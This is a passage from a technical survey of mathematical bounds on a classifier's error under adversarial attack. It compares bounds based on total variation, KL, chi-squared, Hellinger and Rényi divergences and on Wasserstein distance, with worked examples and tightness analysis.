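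*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out that Pinsker's inequality gives no information once KL reaches 2, because total variation (TV) never exceeds 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − e^{−KL}), stays below 1 for every finite KL and is tighter than Pinsker's when KL is above about 1.6. *On f-Divergences* (2018) also cites its simple formula as an advantage, since a more precise inequality of this kind cannot be solved for TV in closed form.

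Pinsker's inequality also wastes information when the clean error is small. A tighter bound comes from applying the data-processing inequality, as before, to the bit that records whether the classifier is wrong:

kl(L_a‖L) ≤ KL(P_adv‖P)

where kl(p‖q) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. *Fano's inequality for random variables* uses the same reduction to coins to prove both the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality and a refined version of Pinsker's. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes, no formula inverts kl, but a computer can easily do it numerically. For a clean error of 1% and a KL of 0.05, Pinsker's inequality limits the adversarial error to 16.8%, and the coin version limits it to 5.5%. The refined inequality gives a formula in between:

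L_a ≤ L + √(2L × KL) + 2KL

The first two terms shrink with the clean error, but 2KL does not.

Some losses take extreme values too often to be sub-Gaussian. Liu and colleagues also treat sub-gamma losses, whose upper tail may fall off only exponentially. The penalty then becomes σ√(2KL) + c × KL, where c describes that tail. This bound can cover unclipped cross-entropy if the classifier very rarely gives the correct label a probability near zero on clean data. A finite sample cannot confirm this condition, because it depends on events too rare to appear in the sample.

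### Hellinger distance

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives a bound that uses only the mean and variance of the clean loss, along with a cap M. Its Hellinger distance H is defined so that H² is half the squared Hellinger divergence used so far. The paper obtains the bound from the determinant of a matrix, but applying Cauchy–Schwarz twice gives the same result.

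Let A = E_P[√r] = 1 − H², which is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no pair in common. Let m = M − ℓ be the distance of the loss from its cap, which is never negative and has mean M − L and variance V on clean data.

1. Since r averages to 1, the variance of √r under P is 1 − A². By Cauchy–Schwarz, the covariance of √r and m is at least −√((1 − A²)V), so E_P[√r × m] ≥ A(M − L) − √((1 − A²)V).
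2. Write √r × m as (√r × √m) × √m. Cauchy–Schwarz now gives E_P[√r × m] ≤ √(M − L_a) × √(M − L), because r × m averages to M − L_a under P.

Combining the two inequalities and squaring gives

L_a ≤ M − [A(M − L) − √((1 − A²)V)]² / (M − L)

The squaring is valid only if the expression in square brackets is nonnegative, which requires H to be small enough. Both steps remain valid even if the attack produces points outside the support of P.

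For the zero-one loss, the bound has a simple geometric form. Choose angles α and β with cos α = A and sin²β = L. Then

L_a ≤ sin²(α + β), provided that α + β is at most 90°

So the divergence can add at most α to the angle for the clean error. In the four-point example, β is 30° and α is about 31°, which gives a rather loose bound of 0.77.

The bound is much tighter in an experiment by Weber and colleagues, in which a classifier has to tell coloured digits from 0 to 4 apart from those from 5 to 9. In the training data, the first group is green and the second is red; in the test data, the colours are swapped. The classifier learns to rely on colour, so it is perfect on the training data and fails on the test data. Weber and colleagues then mix the two datasets. If a share s of the mixture has swapped colours, A² is 1 − s, and the bound for a classifier with no clean errors is 1 − A² = s,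 which is exactly the error rate of a classifier that gets every swapped image wrong. The KL and chi-squared divergences of the mixture from the training data are infinite for every s above 0, because the training data contain no swapped images.

This approach also scales to large networks, because it requires only the network's losses on clean examples and a cap on the loss. Weber and colleagues replace the mean and variance with upper limits estimated from a sample, and obtain informative bounds for EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet. They also compare their Hellinger bound with two bounds based on transport distance, which require a smooth network. In a small synthetic problem, the transport bounds became looser as the network grew, while the Hellinger bound stayed almost the same. But every input in that problem was shifted by the same vector, and an attacker can choose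 a different perturbation for each input.

The bounds for EfficientNet-B7 apply at each value of H, but they don't indicate which value a real change in the data would produce. Weber and colleagues describe estimating H from samples as largely an open problem.

### Choosing a divergence

The table compares the bounds. The fourth column gives the penalty for a classifier that makes no errors on clean data, and the last column shows whether the divergence can stay finite when an attack creates pairs that never occur in clean data.

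| Divergence | Condition on the loss | Upper bound on L_a | Penalty at L = 0 | Finite outside the support of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | between 0 and M | L + M × TV | M × TV | yes |
| Chi-squared, centred | finite variance on clean data | L + √(V × χ²) | 0 | no |
| Chi-squared, uncentred | finite mean square on clean data | L + √(E_P[ℓ²] × χ²) | 0 | no |
| KL | sub-Gaussian on clean data (σ = M/2 if between 0 and M) | L + σ√(2KL) | M√(KL/2) with σ = M/2 | no |
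| Hellinger | between 0 and M, with H small enough | M − [A(M − L) − √((1 − A²)V)]²/(M − L) | M × H²(2 − H²) | yes |

No f-divergence can both stay finite when adversarial data fall outside the support of the clean data and bound an unbounded loss. This limit comes from how fast f(t) grows when t, the ratio of adversarial to clean probability, is large. If f(t)/t levels off, as it does for total variation, Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon, moving a little probability outside the support adds only a little divergence, but an attacker can place that probability where the loss is arbitrarily large. Agrawal and Horel prove that such a divergence gives a bound only for bounded losses. For KL and chi-squared, f(t)/t grows without limit. These divergences can bound an unbounded loss if its extreme values are rare enough on clean data, but they become infinite if any adversarial probability lies outside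 the support.

The zeros in the table have a similar limitation. A finite chi-squared divergence means that the attack produces only pairs that clean data also contain. A classifier that makes no errors on clean data therefore makes none under attack, so a penalty of 0 is correct. If an attack fools such a classifier, the chi-squared divergence must be infinite.

Total variation is the best divergence to use if we know its value and know only the range of the loss. Liu and colleagues show that it gives a bound at least as tight as their range-based bounds from KL, chi-squared, Hellinger and several other f-divergences. The other divergences can give a tighter bound only by using more information about the clean loss, such as its variance.

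Whether the chi-squared bound helps depends on the density ratios. Suppose an attack sends 1% of the data into a region where clean data fall with probability one in a million. Total variation is about 0.01 and KL about 0.08, but chi-squared is about 100 because it squares the density ratio, which is 10,000 in that region. For a classifier with a clean error of 5%, the total variation bound on the adversarial error is 6%, while the chi-squared bound is above 100% and is useless.

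Suppose that an attack makes half of the clean data 1.5 times as likely and the other half 0.5 times as likely. Total variation and chi-squared are both 0.25. For a clean error of 1%, the total variation bound on the adversarial error is 26%, and the chi-squared bound is only 6%. The chi-squared bound is still too pessimistic, because no pair has become more than 1.5 times as likely. The largest density ratio alone therefore limits the adversarial error to 1.5%.

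## Bounds based on the density ratio

The largest density ratio gives the simplest bound of all. Suppose no labelled pair becomes more than K times as likely under attack. Then r ≤ K everywhere, and for any loss that is never negative,

L_a = E_P[ℓ × r] ≤ K × L

The bound holds even if the loss is unbounded or has infinite variance. In the four-point example, K is 2 and the clean error is ¼, so the bound is ½, which is the true adversarial error. The bound equals the adversarial loss whenever the attack makes every pair with a positive loss exactly K times as likely. For error rates, the bound is informative only if K is below 1/L. With a clean error of 5%, for example, the bound reaches 100% at K = 20.

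K is a maximum, so a single pair can determine it, however rare that pair is. If an attack raises the probability of one image from one in a billion to one in a million and changes almost nothing else, K is 1,000, although the error rate can rise by only about a millionth. The average ratio is less sensitive to such cases.

### The Rényi family

For an order α above 1, let

d_α(P_adv‖P) = (E_P[r^α])^{1/(α−1)} = (E_{P_adv}[r^{α−1}])^{1/(α−1)}

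The Rényi divergence D_α is the logarithm of d_α. The second expression shows that d_α is a kind of average of the density ratio over attacked data, and that a higher order gives more weight to the largest ratios. Three orders have familiar values:

| Order α | d_α | Four points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as a limit) | e^KL, the geometric mean of r on attacked data | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 + χ², the ordinary mean of r on attacked data | 1.50 |
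| ∞ (as a limit) | K, the largest ratio | 2.00 |

Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that D_α never decreases as α grows, so d_α is at most K at every order. They also show that the data-processing inequality holds for the whole family.

### The Rényi bound and its proof

For a loss between 0 and M, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove that

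L_a ≤ (d_α × L)^{(α−1)/α} × M^{1/α}

The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which is E[uv] ≤ (E[u^α])^{1/α} × (E[v^{α/(α−1)}])^{(α−1)/α} for nonnegative u and v. Setting α = 2 gives Cauchy–Schwarz.

1. Take u = r and v = ℓ, and average over clean data. The left side is L_a. On the right, (E_P[r^α])^{1/α} equals d_α^{(α−1)/α}, so L_a ≤ (d_α × E_P[ℓ^{α/(α−1)}])^{(α−1)/α}.
2. Write ℓ^{α/(α−1)} as ℓ × ℓ^{1/(α−1)}. Since ℓ ≤ M, this is at most ℓ × M^{1/(α−1)}, whose average is L × M^{1/(α−1)}. Substituting it into step 1 gives the result.

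Step 1 alone works for an unbounded loss if the average of ℓ^{α/(α−1)} is finite. As α grows, that exponent falls towards 1, and the bound becomes K × L, which no longer depends on the cap. As α approaches 1, the bound approaches M, which makes it useless, although a separate KL bound exists.

At order 2 the centred chi-squared bound is always at least as good, because

L + √V × √χ² ≤ √(L² + V) × √(1 + χ²)

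and the right-hand side is the bound from step 1. The Rényi proof loses ground because it never uses the fact that r averages to 1. If the attack changes nothing, d_2 is 1, yet the order-2 bound turns a clean error of 1% into 10%. (For larger divergences, Mansour and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound.)

### One clean error at three orders

Two attacks from the previous section show how the choice of order matters. The spread-out attack makes half of the clean data 1.5 times as likely and the other half 0.5 times as likely. The concentrated attack sends 1% of the data into a region that holds a millionth of the clean data. The clean error is 1% in both cases.

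| Order α | Spread-out: d_α | Spread-out: bound | Concentrated: d_α | Concentrated: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 23% | 3.9 | 34% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 11% | 101 | above 100% |
| ∞ | 1.5 | 1.5% | 10,000 | above 100% |

Raising the order brings the exponent on the clean error closer to 1, which tightens the bound, but it also raises d_α, which loosens it. For the spread-out attack, d_α barely grows, so the largest ratio gives the best bound. For the concentrated attack, the best order is about 1.45, and even there the bound is 33%. The total-variation bound is instead larger for the spread-out attack (26%) than for the concentrated one (2%). Since the Rényi bound holds at every order, anyone who knows the ratios can compute it at many orders and keep the smallest value.

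### Multiplicative and additive bounds

Like the earlier multiplicative bound, the Rényi bound goes to zero as the clean loss does, while an additive penalty remains. This difference matters most for rare events, which is why cryptographers use Rényi divergences. *Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography* (Bai, Lepoint and colleagues, 2017) studies proofs that use an attacker's chance of success under one distribution to bound it under another. An additive argument works only if the total variation is smaller than the attacker's chance of success, which may be tiny, but a ratio argument works even when the ratio is fairly large.

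They illustrate this with two normal distributions that differ only in their centres. To apply the example to an adversarial attack, suppose that clean inputs all belong to one class and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that the attack adds 1 to every input. The largest ratio is infinite because r grows without bound as x increases, but d_α is e^{α/2}, which is finite for every finite order α. The total variation is 0.383.

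| Clean error | Total-variation bound | Rényi bound at the best order | Worst classifier with this clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 9.2% |
| 0.01% | 38.3% | 0.44% | 0.33% |

Reducing the classifier's error on clean data by a factor of 100 barely changes the additive bound, but it reduces the Rényi bound by a factor of nearly 30. The Rényi bound is also close to the best possible value here.

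### Attacks that concentrate on rare inputs

The normal example favors ratio bounds because the attack shifts every input in the same way, regardless of the classifier. A real attacker looks for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For an accurate classifier these are rare in clean data, so a successful attack must make them much more common. Since L_a ≤ K × L, K must be at least L_a/L. For the CIFAR-10 model whose error rises from 6.4% to 26.9%, K must be at least 4.2. K would be that low only if the attack made all the model's clean errors more common by the same factor, and an attacker has no reason to do that.

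Lowering the order α doesn't always reduce d_α. Suppose an attack restricts the clean distribution P to some region A. Van Erven and Harremoës show that d_α is then 1/P(A) at every order. If A contains 1% of the clean data, d_α is 100 whether α is 1.1 or infinite.

The demand is harder to meet in high dimension. When the coordinates of an input are independent in both distributions, d_α is the product of its values for the individual coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each contributed a factor of only 1.01, d_α would be about 19 trillion. This is only an illustration, because neighbouring colour values are far from independent, but it shows that many tiny shifts can combine to produce an enormous ratio. If an attack reaches any input outside the support of P, d_α is infinite.

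### Labels that change

Mansour and colleagues compare only the distributions of inputs, under the shared-labelling assumption. The proof also works for distributions of labelled pairs, and Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018) write it out in that form in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*.

If one prefers to compare inputs, there are two ways to allow for changed labels. Mansour and colleagues add a term. For a loss that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the zero-one loss, their result for a single source is

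L_a ≤ (d_α × L)^{(α−1)/α} × M^{1/α} + δ

where δ is the average loss between the clean and adversarial labelling functions on attacked inputs. It plays the same role as the disagreement term that Zhao and colleagues add to the total-variation bound, and it again makes the bound exact in the swap example.

Hoffman and colleagues instead multiply the clean loss by a factor based on the Rényi divergence between the two label distributions at each input. This suits labels that are noisy in both distributions. It fails for the swap, where the factor is infinite because the attack gives each input a label that it never has in clean data. The additive term is therefore more useful for attacks that occasionally produce an invalid image.

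### A ratio bound for weighted votes

PAC-Bayesian theory studies a probability distribution ρ over classifiers instead of a single classifier. Its basic quantity is L(ρ), the error rate of a classifier drawn at random from ρ. A majority vote weighted by ρ has an error rate of at most 2L(ρ). *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) uses the density ratio to bound L(ρ) on an unlabeled target distribution.

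They begin by drawing two classifiers independently from ρ. When there are only two classes, the classifiers disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so

L(ρ) = ½ × (probability that they disagree) + (probability that both are wrong)

With more classes two wrong classifiers can also disagree, and the left side is then at most the right. Measuring disagreement takes no labels, so one can do it directly on target inputs. Only the joint error, the probability that both are wrong, has to be carried over from the source. Write dis_a(ρ) for the disagreement on attacked data and e(ρ) for the joint error on clean data. In the notation used here, the bound is

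L_a(ρ) ≤ ½ dis_a(ρ) + β_q × e(ρ)^{1−1/q} + η, with β_q = (E_P[r^q])^{1/q}

The middle term comes from Hölder's inequality, just as in the Rényi bound. If the attack stays within the support of P, β_q equals d_q^{(q−1)/q}, so β_2 is √(1 + χ²) and β_∞ is K. If ρ puts all its weight on one classifier, the disagreement is zero and the bound reduces to the Rényi bound with M = 1. (Germain and colleagues state the result for every q above 0, but Hölder's inequality needs q above 1, and the bound can fail below that.)

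The last term, η, covers attacked pairs outside the support of P. It is the probability of such pairs times the highest error rate of any classifier in the family on them, so it is at most that probability. β_q averages over clean data only, so it stays finite where d_α does not. Suppose an attack sends half of the data to inputs that clean data never contain and leaves the other half unchanged. Then d_α is infinite, but r is ½ throughout the clean data, β_q is ½ at every order and η is at most ½. Germain and colleagues assume that η is small, which is natural for two related datasets but questionable for an attack.

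When the attacked data stays within the support of the clean data, measuring the disagreement on attacked data can tighten the bound but never loosen it. At q = ∞ the bound is ½ dis_a + K × e, which is at most K times the clean error because disagreement can grow at most K-fold. Suppose the clean error is 5%, made up of a joint error of 2% and half of a 6% disagreement. If K is 4 and the disagreement on attacked data is 10%, the bound is 5% + 8% = 13%, while K times the clean error is 20%.

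Germain and colleagues also give a version for finite samples. Its error term depends on the KL divergence between ρ and a prior, a distribution over classifiers chosen before seeing the data. The density ratio also multiplies part of this error term. The error term is 3.3 percentage points if K is 1 and 8.2 if K is 4, given 10,000 examples from each distribution, a KL divergence of 50, 95% confidence and both tuning parameters set to 1.

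### When the target is an attack

The Rényi and PAC-Bayesian inequalities hold for any two fixed distributions, including P and P_adv, but they are harder to use for training under attack. In domain adaptation, the target distribution doesn't depend on the classifier, so β_q and η are the same for every ρ. Germain and colleagues rely on this when they treat β_∞ as a constant to tune while minimising the other terms. Under attack, β_q and η change with ρ. A vote with a lower joint error on clean data may have a larger ratio, so minimising the other terms could make the bound worse.

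The finite-sample version has a related problem. It holds for every ρ at once, but only for target examples drawn from a distribution fixed in advance. It would therefore apply to perturbations that an attacker computed against some other, fixed classifier and reused, but not to perturbations computed against the vote itself after training.

If the attacker has to choose a perturbation before the random draw from ρ, all the classifiers face the same adversarial distribution. But if the attacker knows the draw, each classifier faces its own P_adv, so there is no single distribution on which to measure disagreement and joint error.

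Germain and colleagues split the error because they have no target labels. Attacked examples do have labels, so anyone who can run the attack can measure the adversarial loss directly. A ratio bound therefore adds something only when nobody has run the attack but someone can limit its effect on the distribution.

For such an attack, the reference can be a mixture of distributions instead of clean data alone. Mansour and colleagues developed their bound for several source distributions and measure the divergence from the target to the nearest mixture of them. The sources could be clean data and the outputs of known attacks on a fixed classifier. If the classifier's loss is at most s on each source, it is at most s on every mixture, so the Rényi bound holds with s in place of L. A new attack that resembles known ones may be close to such a mixture even if it is far from clean data.

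### Randomised classifiers

Rényi divergence also appears in a bound that looks almost the same but compares distributions over labels instead of the data distributions P and P_adv. A randomised classifier draws its answer from a distribution m(x) over labels. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) uses the divergence between m(x) and m(x′), where x′ is a perturbed version of the input x.

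Suppose that for all x and x′ within the budget of each other, the total variation between m(x) and m(x′) is at most t. Then

L_max ≤ L + t

If instead d_α(m(x′)‖m(x)) is at most D for all such x and x′, then

L_max ≤ (D × L)^{(α−1)/α}

To prove the Rényi version, Pinot and colleagues apply the ratio argument to one example at a time, taking the event to be that the drawn label is wrong. The resulting bound holds for the worst x′, so it still holds after taking the maximum inside L_max. They then average over examples, using the fact that the average of a concave power is at most the same power of the average.

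These bounds cover the worst-case adversarial loss, so they hold for every attack within the budget, even when perturbed inputs lie outside the support of P. They require the classifier to meet a condition that an ordinary deterministic network fails wherever its predicted label changes within the budget. The designer can meet the condition by adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to the input before an ordinary network classifies it. By the data-processing inequality, the label distributions at x and x′ are then no further apart than the distributions of the two noisy inputs, so d_α ≤ e^{αs²/(2σ²)} for a perturbation of Euclidean length s.

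Requiring a small Rényi divergence is strict here as well. The earlier *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) gives this strictness as a reason to use the Rényi divergence, because limiting it also limits most other common divergences. The requirement is easier to meet for noise than for data distributions because the defender chooses the noise, whereas the attacker chooses P_adv.

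If σ equals the budget, the noisy inputs differ by at most one standard deviation, and the figures from the normal example apply. For a clean error of 1%, the additive bound is 39% and the best Rényi bound is 13%. For a clean error of 18%, they are 56% and 70%, so the additive bound is better. The networks that Pinot and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 are close to the second case, with a reported clean accuracy above 82% and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5.

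Pinot and colleagues also bound the gap between expected and training loss for classifiers that meet the total-variation condition. The bound grows with the number of balls needed to cover all possible inputs, where each ball's radius is the budget. This number can be extremely large for images, and they leave open how to find a narrower class of classifiers with a better bound.

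## How tight the bounds are

An upper bound can be valid and still lie far above the true loss. To measure the gap, we can find the smallest divergence an attack must create to raise the error rate by a given amount. If the bound equals the true error rate at that divergence, no better bound is possible from the same quantities. The running example in this section is a classifier with an error rate of 5% on clean data and 50% under attack.

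### The divergence that a successful attack must create

By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between P_adv and P is again at least the divergence between two coins, which here land heads 50% and 5% of the time:

- Total variation: 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45
- Chi-squared: (0.50 − 0.05)²/(0.05 × 0.95) = 4.26
- KL: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95) = 0.83 nats (the unit of KL under natural logarithms)
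- Largest density ratio: 0.50/0.05 = 10

For labelled pairs, this argument needs no assumption. If we compare inputs alone, the input alone must determine whether the classifier's answer is wrong, which the shared-labelling assumption guarantees. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, get the same property by definition, because they compare the classifier's answer on a perturbed input with the correct label of that perturbed input. Most authors use the label of the original input instead. The two definitions agree whenever the perturbation doesn't change the correct label. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the original label because perturbed inputs usually have no labels of their own.

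The next table gives the minimum divergence for attacks of different strength on the same classifier.

| Error under attack | Total variation | Chi-squared | KL | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 4.26 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 19 | 3.00 | 20 |

The minimum divergence also depends on how accurate the classifier is on clean data. If the clean error is 1% instead of 5%, an attack that raises it to 50% needs a chi-squared divergence of at least 24 and a largest ratio of at least 50, while the minimum total variation rises only from 0.45 to 0.49. For the CIFAR-10 model whose error rises from 6.4% to 26.9%, the minimum is 0.70 for chi-squared and 0.21 for KL.

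### Putting the minimum back into the bounds

One distribution reaches all four minimum values at once. It multiplies the probability of every misclassified pair by 10 and the probability of every other pair by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The density ratio then depends only on whether the classifier is wrong, so reducing the data to a bit loses nothing. Here is what each bound gives for this distribution:

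| Bound | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 + 0.45 | 50% |
| Chi-squared, centred | 0.05 + √(0.0475 × 4.263) | 50% |
| Largest ratio | 10 × 0.05 | 50% |
| Hellinger | sin²(12.9° + 32.1°) | 50% |
| KL, coin version | solve kl(L_a‖0.05) = 0.830 | 50% |
| Chi-squared, uncentred | 0.05 + √(0.05 × 4.263) | 51.2% |
| Rényi, order 2 | √(0.05 × 5.263) | 51.3% |
| √L × (1 + √χ²) | 0.2236 × (1 + 2.065) | 68.5% |
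| KL with Pinsker's inequality | 0.05 + √(0.830/2) | 69.4% |
| Twice the total variation | 0.05 + 2 × 0.45 | 95% |

This two-level distribution meets the equality conditions given earlier for the total-variation, centred chi-squared and largest-ratio bounds. The bound √L × (1 + √χ²) is looser because its proof replaces the clean average of √ℓ with √L. For the zero-one loss, √ℓ equals ℓ, so the proof uses 0.224 where the true average is 0.05. This accounts for the whole difference between 68.5% and 51.2%. Doubling the total variation also gives a looser bound, because it counts the same probability twice, once when it leaves the correct pairs and once when it reaches the misclassified ones.

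Pinsker's inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so it must allow for a standard deviation as large as ½. At a clean error of 5%, the standard deviation is only 0.218. This difference matters most for weak attacks. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that most smooth f-divergences behave like chi-squared when the density ratio stays near 1. KL is then about half of chi-squared, and the best possible bound is close to L + √(2V × KL), where L and V are the mean and variance of the clean loss. At 5% clean error, the penalty added to L is 2.3 times smaller than Pinsker's. For example, an attack that raises the error from 5% to 6% needs a KL of only 0.00099. With that KL, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 7.2%, and the approximation gives 5.97%.

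A bound that is tight for small divergences can be useless for large ones. The refined formula L + √(2L × KL) + 2KL gave a tight bound earlier, when the KL was 0.05. Here the KL is 0.83, and the formula gives 0.05 + 0.29 + 1.66, or 200%.

### The worst distribution at a given divergence

The two-level distribution is the worst case for every f-divergence. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* with an averaging argument. Given any distribution within a fixed divergence of the clean data, they replace its density ratio on the misclassified pairs with the average ratio there, and do the same on the correctly classified pairs. This leaves the error rate unchanged and, because f is convex, cannot increase the divergence. A search for the worst case therefore needs to consider only two numbers, the ratio on errors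 and the ratio on correct answers.

The worst-case error within a fixed divergence depends on the classifier only through its clean error. A lower clean error always gives a lower worst case, unless the worst case is already 100%. At the same divergence limit, even the best possible f-divergence bound is identical for two classifiers with the same clean error, including when only one of them withstands small perturbations. Their bounds can differ only if the attack creates a different divergence against each.

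Training against all distributions within a fixed divergence therefore doesn't help reduce the worst-case error rate, because the classifier with the lowest clean error also has the lowest worst-case error. It can even raise the error, because training uses a smooth loss in place of the error rate. On MNIST with linear models and a KL limit of 0.5, such training raised the test error from 10.0% to 11.5%. By the coin formula, this raises the worst-case error, which the training was meant to reduce, from 49.5% to 52.4%.

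Hu, Niu and colleagues argue that an adversary who can reweight every example separately has too much freedom, so they let it reweight only whole groups, such as classes. On a dataset of handwritten letters, training against this weaker adversary cut the worst-case error under class reweighting from 36.6% to 22.5%, but raised the clean error from 14.3% to 19.3%. So the bound becomes useful for training once the set of distributions reflects a realistic change. For an attack on inputs, the corresponding restriction is the perturbation budget.

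### The lower bound for Rényi divergence

Mansour and colleagues use the same two-level distribution to test their Rényi bound. Their Theorem 6 concerns the zero-one loss. In the notation used here, it takes a classifier with clean error L and a limit d on d_α, where d^{α−1} is at least 1 + L. Some distribution within this limit then has an error rate of

(d^{α−1} − 1)^{1/α} × L^{(α−1)/α}

The construction has three steps.

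1. Multiply the probability of every misclassified input by s = ((d^{α−1} − 1)/L)^{1/α}. The error rate becomes s × L, which is the value in the theorem.
2. Multiply the probability of all other inputs by (1 − sL)/(1 − L), so that the total is still 1.
3. Compute E_P[r^α]. The misclassified inputs contribute s^α × L, which equals d^{α−1} − 1, and the others contribute at most 1. The sum is at most d^{α−1}, so d_α is at most d.

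Dividing this error rate by the upper bound, (d × L)^{(α−1)/α}, gives

lower bound/upper bound = (1 − d^{−(α−1)})^{1/α}

In the running example, d_2 is 5.263. The theorem guarantees a distribution with an error rate of 46.2%, and the upper bound is 51.3%, so the ratio of the lower bound to the upper is 0.90. (The paper calls this the ratio of the upper bound to the lower, which is the wrong way round.) The true maximum is 50%, which the centred chi-squared bound gives exactly.

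Mansour and colleagues call their bound "almost tight", which is fair for large divergences but not for small ones. For order 2, the smallest limit the theorem allows is d = 1.05. At that limit, the construction leaves the error at 5%, while the upper bound is 22.9%, more than twice the true maximum of 9.9%.

The theorem also requires s × L to be at most 1, a condition the paper omits. At order 2 with a clean error of 5%, d can therefore be at most 21. For d = 41, the formula would give an error rate of 141%.

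### Distributions that an attacker can reach

All these results show that some distribution reaches the bound, but not that an attacker can produce that distribution. An f-divergence depends only on density ratios, so rearranging the input space would not change it. The perturbation budget, however, restricts the attacker to nearby inputs.

A lemma by Pydi and Jog limits how much probability an attack can put on a set of inputs. With a budget of ε, the maximum is the clean probability of all inputs within ε of that set, and some deterministic attack achieves it. To reach an error rate of 50%, an attacker therefore needs half of the clean examples to lie within ε of an input the classifier mislabels.

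Suppose clean inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, all with label A, and the classifier is wrong on everything below 5. An attacker with a budget of 1, who can move each input by at most 1, can push only the inputs between 5 and 6 into that region, so the error rate cannot exceed 6%, however large a divergence the attack creates. A distribution with half its mass spread evenly below 5 and the other half spread evenly over the rest has an error rate of 50% and a chi-squared divergence of 4.26 from the clean data, but reaching it takes a budget of 45. A bound that uses only the clean error rate and the divergence must still allow for that distribution, even when the attacker's budget is 1.

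In high dimension the budget can be much less of an obstacle. Diochnos and colleagues study strings of n bits, all equally likely, where the attacker may flip a limited number of bits. They prove that for any classifier with an error rate of 1%, about 1.17√n flips are enough to raise it to 50%. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which identifies the sets of strings with the fewest close neighbours. Even if the classifier's errors form such a set, half of all strings lie within 117 flips of an error. (They caution that the result doesn't cover the distributions that produce images.)

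Even where an attack can reach 50%, it may create far more divergence than the minimum. Suppose the classifier is wrong on every string with at most 4,883 ones, which is about 1% of all strings. The attacker takes each string with between 4,884 and 5,000 ones and changes randomly chosen ones to zeros until 4,883 ones remain. About half of the adversarial data then has exactly 4,883 ones, compared with 0.05% of the clean data.

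| Divergence | Minimum for 1% to 50% | This attack | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.49 | 0.49 | 50% |
| KL (coin version) | 1.6 | 3.4 | about 83% |
| Chi-squared (centred) | 24 | about 470 | above 100% |
| Largest ratio | 50 | about 950 | above 100% |

The total variation bound stays exact because it does not depend on where in the error region the attack puts probability. The other divergences reach their minimum only if the attack makes all clean errors more common by the same factor, but an attack that searches for the nearest error tends to stop at the edge of the region. The tightness of the chi-squared and ratio bounds is therefore only weak evidence of how they perform against real attacks.

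### Tightness for a transport distance

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, use it to study whether a classifier's robustness on generated images carries over to real ones. They measure robustness by R, the average distance from an example to the nearest input that the classifier mislabels. They prove that R differs between any two distributions with the same class proportions by at most the Wasserstein distance, computed within each class and then averaged over the classes.

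This bound is provably tight. For any data distribution, any classifier and any amount d up to R, there is another distribution at Wasserstein distance d whose R is lower by exactly d. It can be constructed by moving every example a fraction t of the way towards its nearest misclassified input. Since R is the average distance to that input, the examples move by t × R on average, and R falls to (1 − t) × R. For example, if R is 4 and t is ¼, the examples move by 1 on average and R falls to 3.

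This extremal distribution results from perturbing inputs towards errors, as an attacker does. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) has a related result for training with a penalty on the transport cost, where suitably perturbing each training example produces a worst-case distribution. Nothing similar holds for f-divergences, whose extremal distribution makes some inputs more probable without regard to where the extra probability could come from.

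The Wasserstein distance still doesn't match an attacker's constraint exactly, because it limits the average movement of the examples, while a perturbation budget limits the movement of each one. If half of the examples are 2 away from an error and half are 6 away, R is again 4, but the construction with t = ¼ moves them by 0.5 and 1.5, and a budget of 1 allows only the smaller movement. The theorem also concerns a distance, not an error rate, so it can't be compared directly with the figure of 50%. Sehwag and colleagues note that it covers one classifier at a time, so a training algorithm might produce classifiers whose robustness carries over much better than the bound suggests. They leave finding such an algorithm as an open question.

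### When a bound only restates the attack's success

For a fixed classifier, an attack that produces only a small divergence can't raise the error much. If the clean error is 5% and the total variation is 0.1, the error under attack is at most 15%. If the attack raises the error to 50%, the total variation must be at least 0.45. Both statements follow from the same inequality, so a large divergence is a consequence of the attack's success as well as a reason for it.

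The bound is circular when the only way to learn the divergence is to run the attack. In the example with strings of bits, the total variation is 0.49 because the attack moved 49% of the data from correct answers to errors, so reporting 0.49 restates the drop in accuracy.

An explanation of the loss under attack has to start from something that can be known without the attack's result. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) starts from the distance between classes. It pairs examples of one class with examples of another, equally common class that lie within the attack budget. The attacker can turn the first example in a pair into the second. The classifier then gives the same answer for both, so it gets one of them wrong. If 80% of the data can be paired, every classifier has an error rate of at least 40% under attack, even one that makes no errors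 on clean data.

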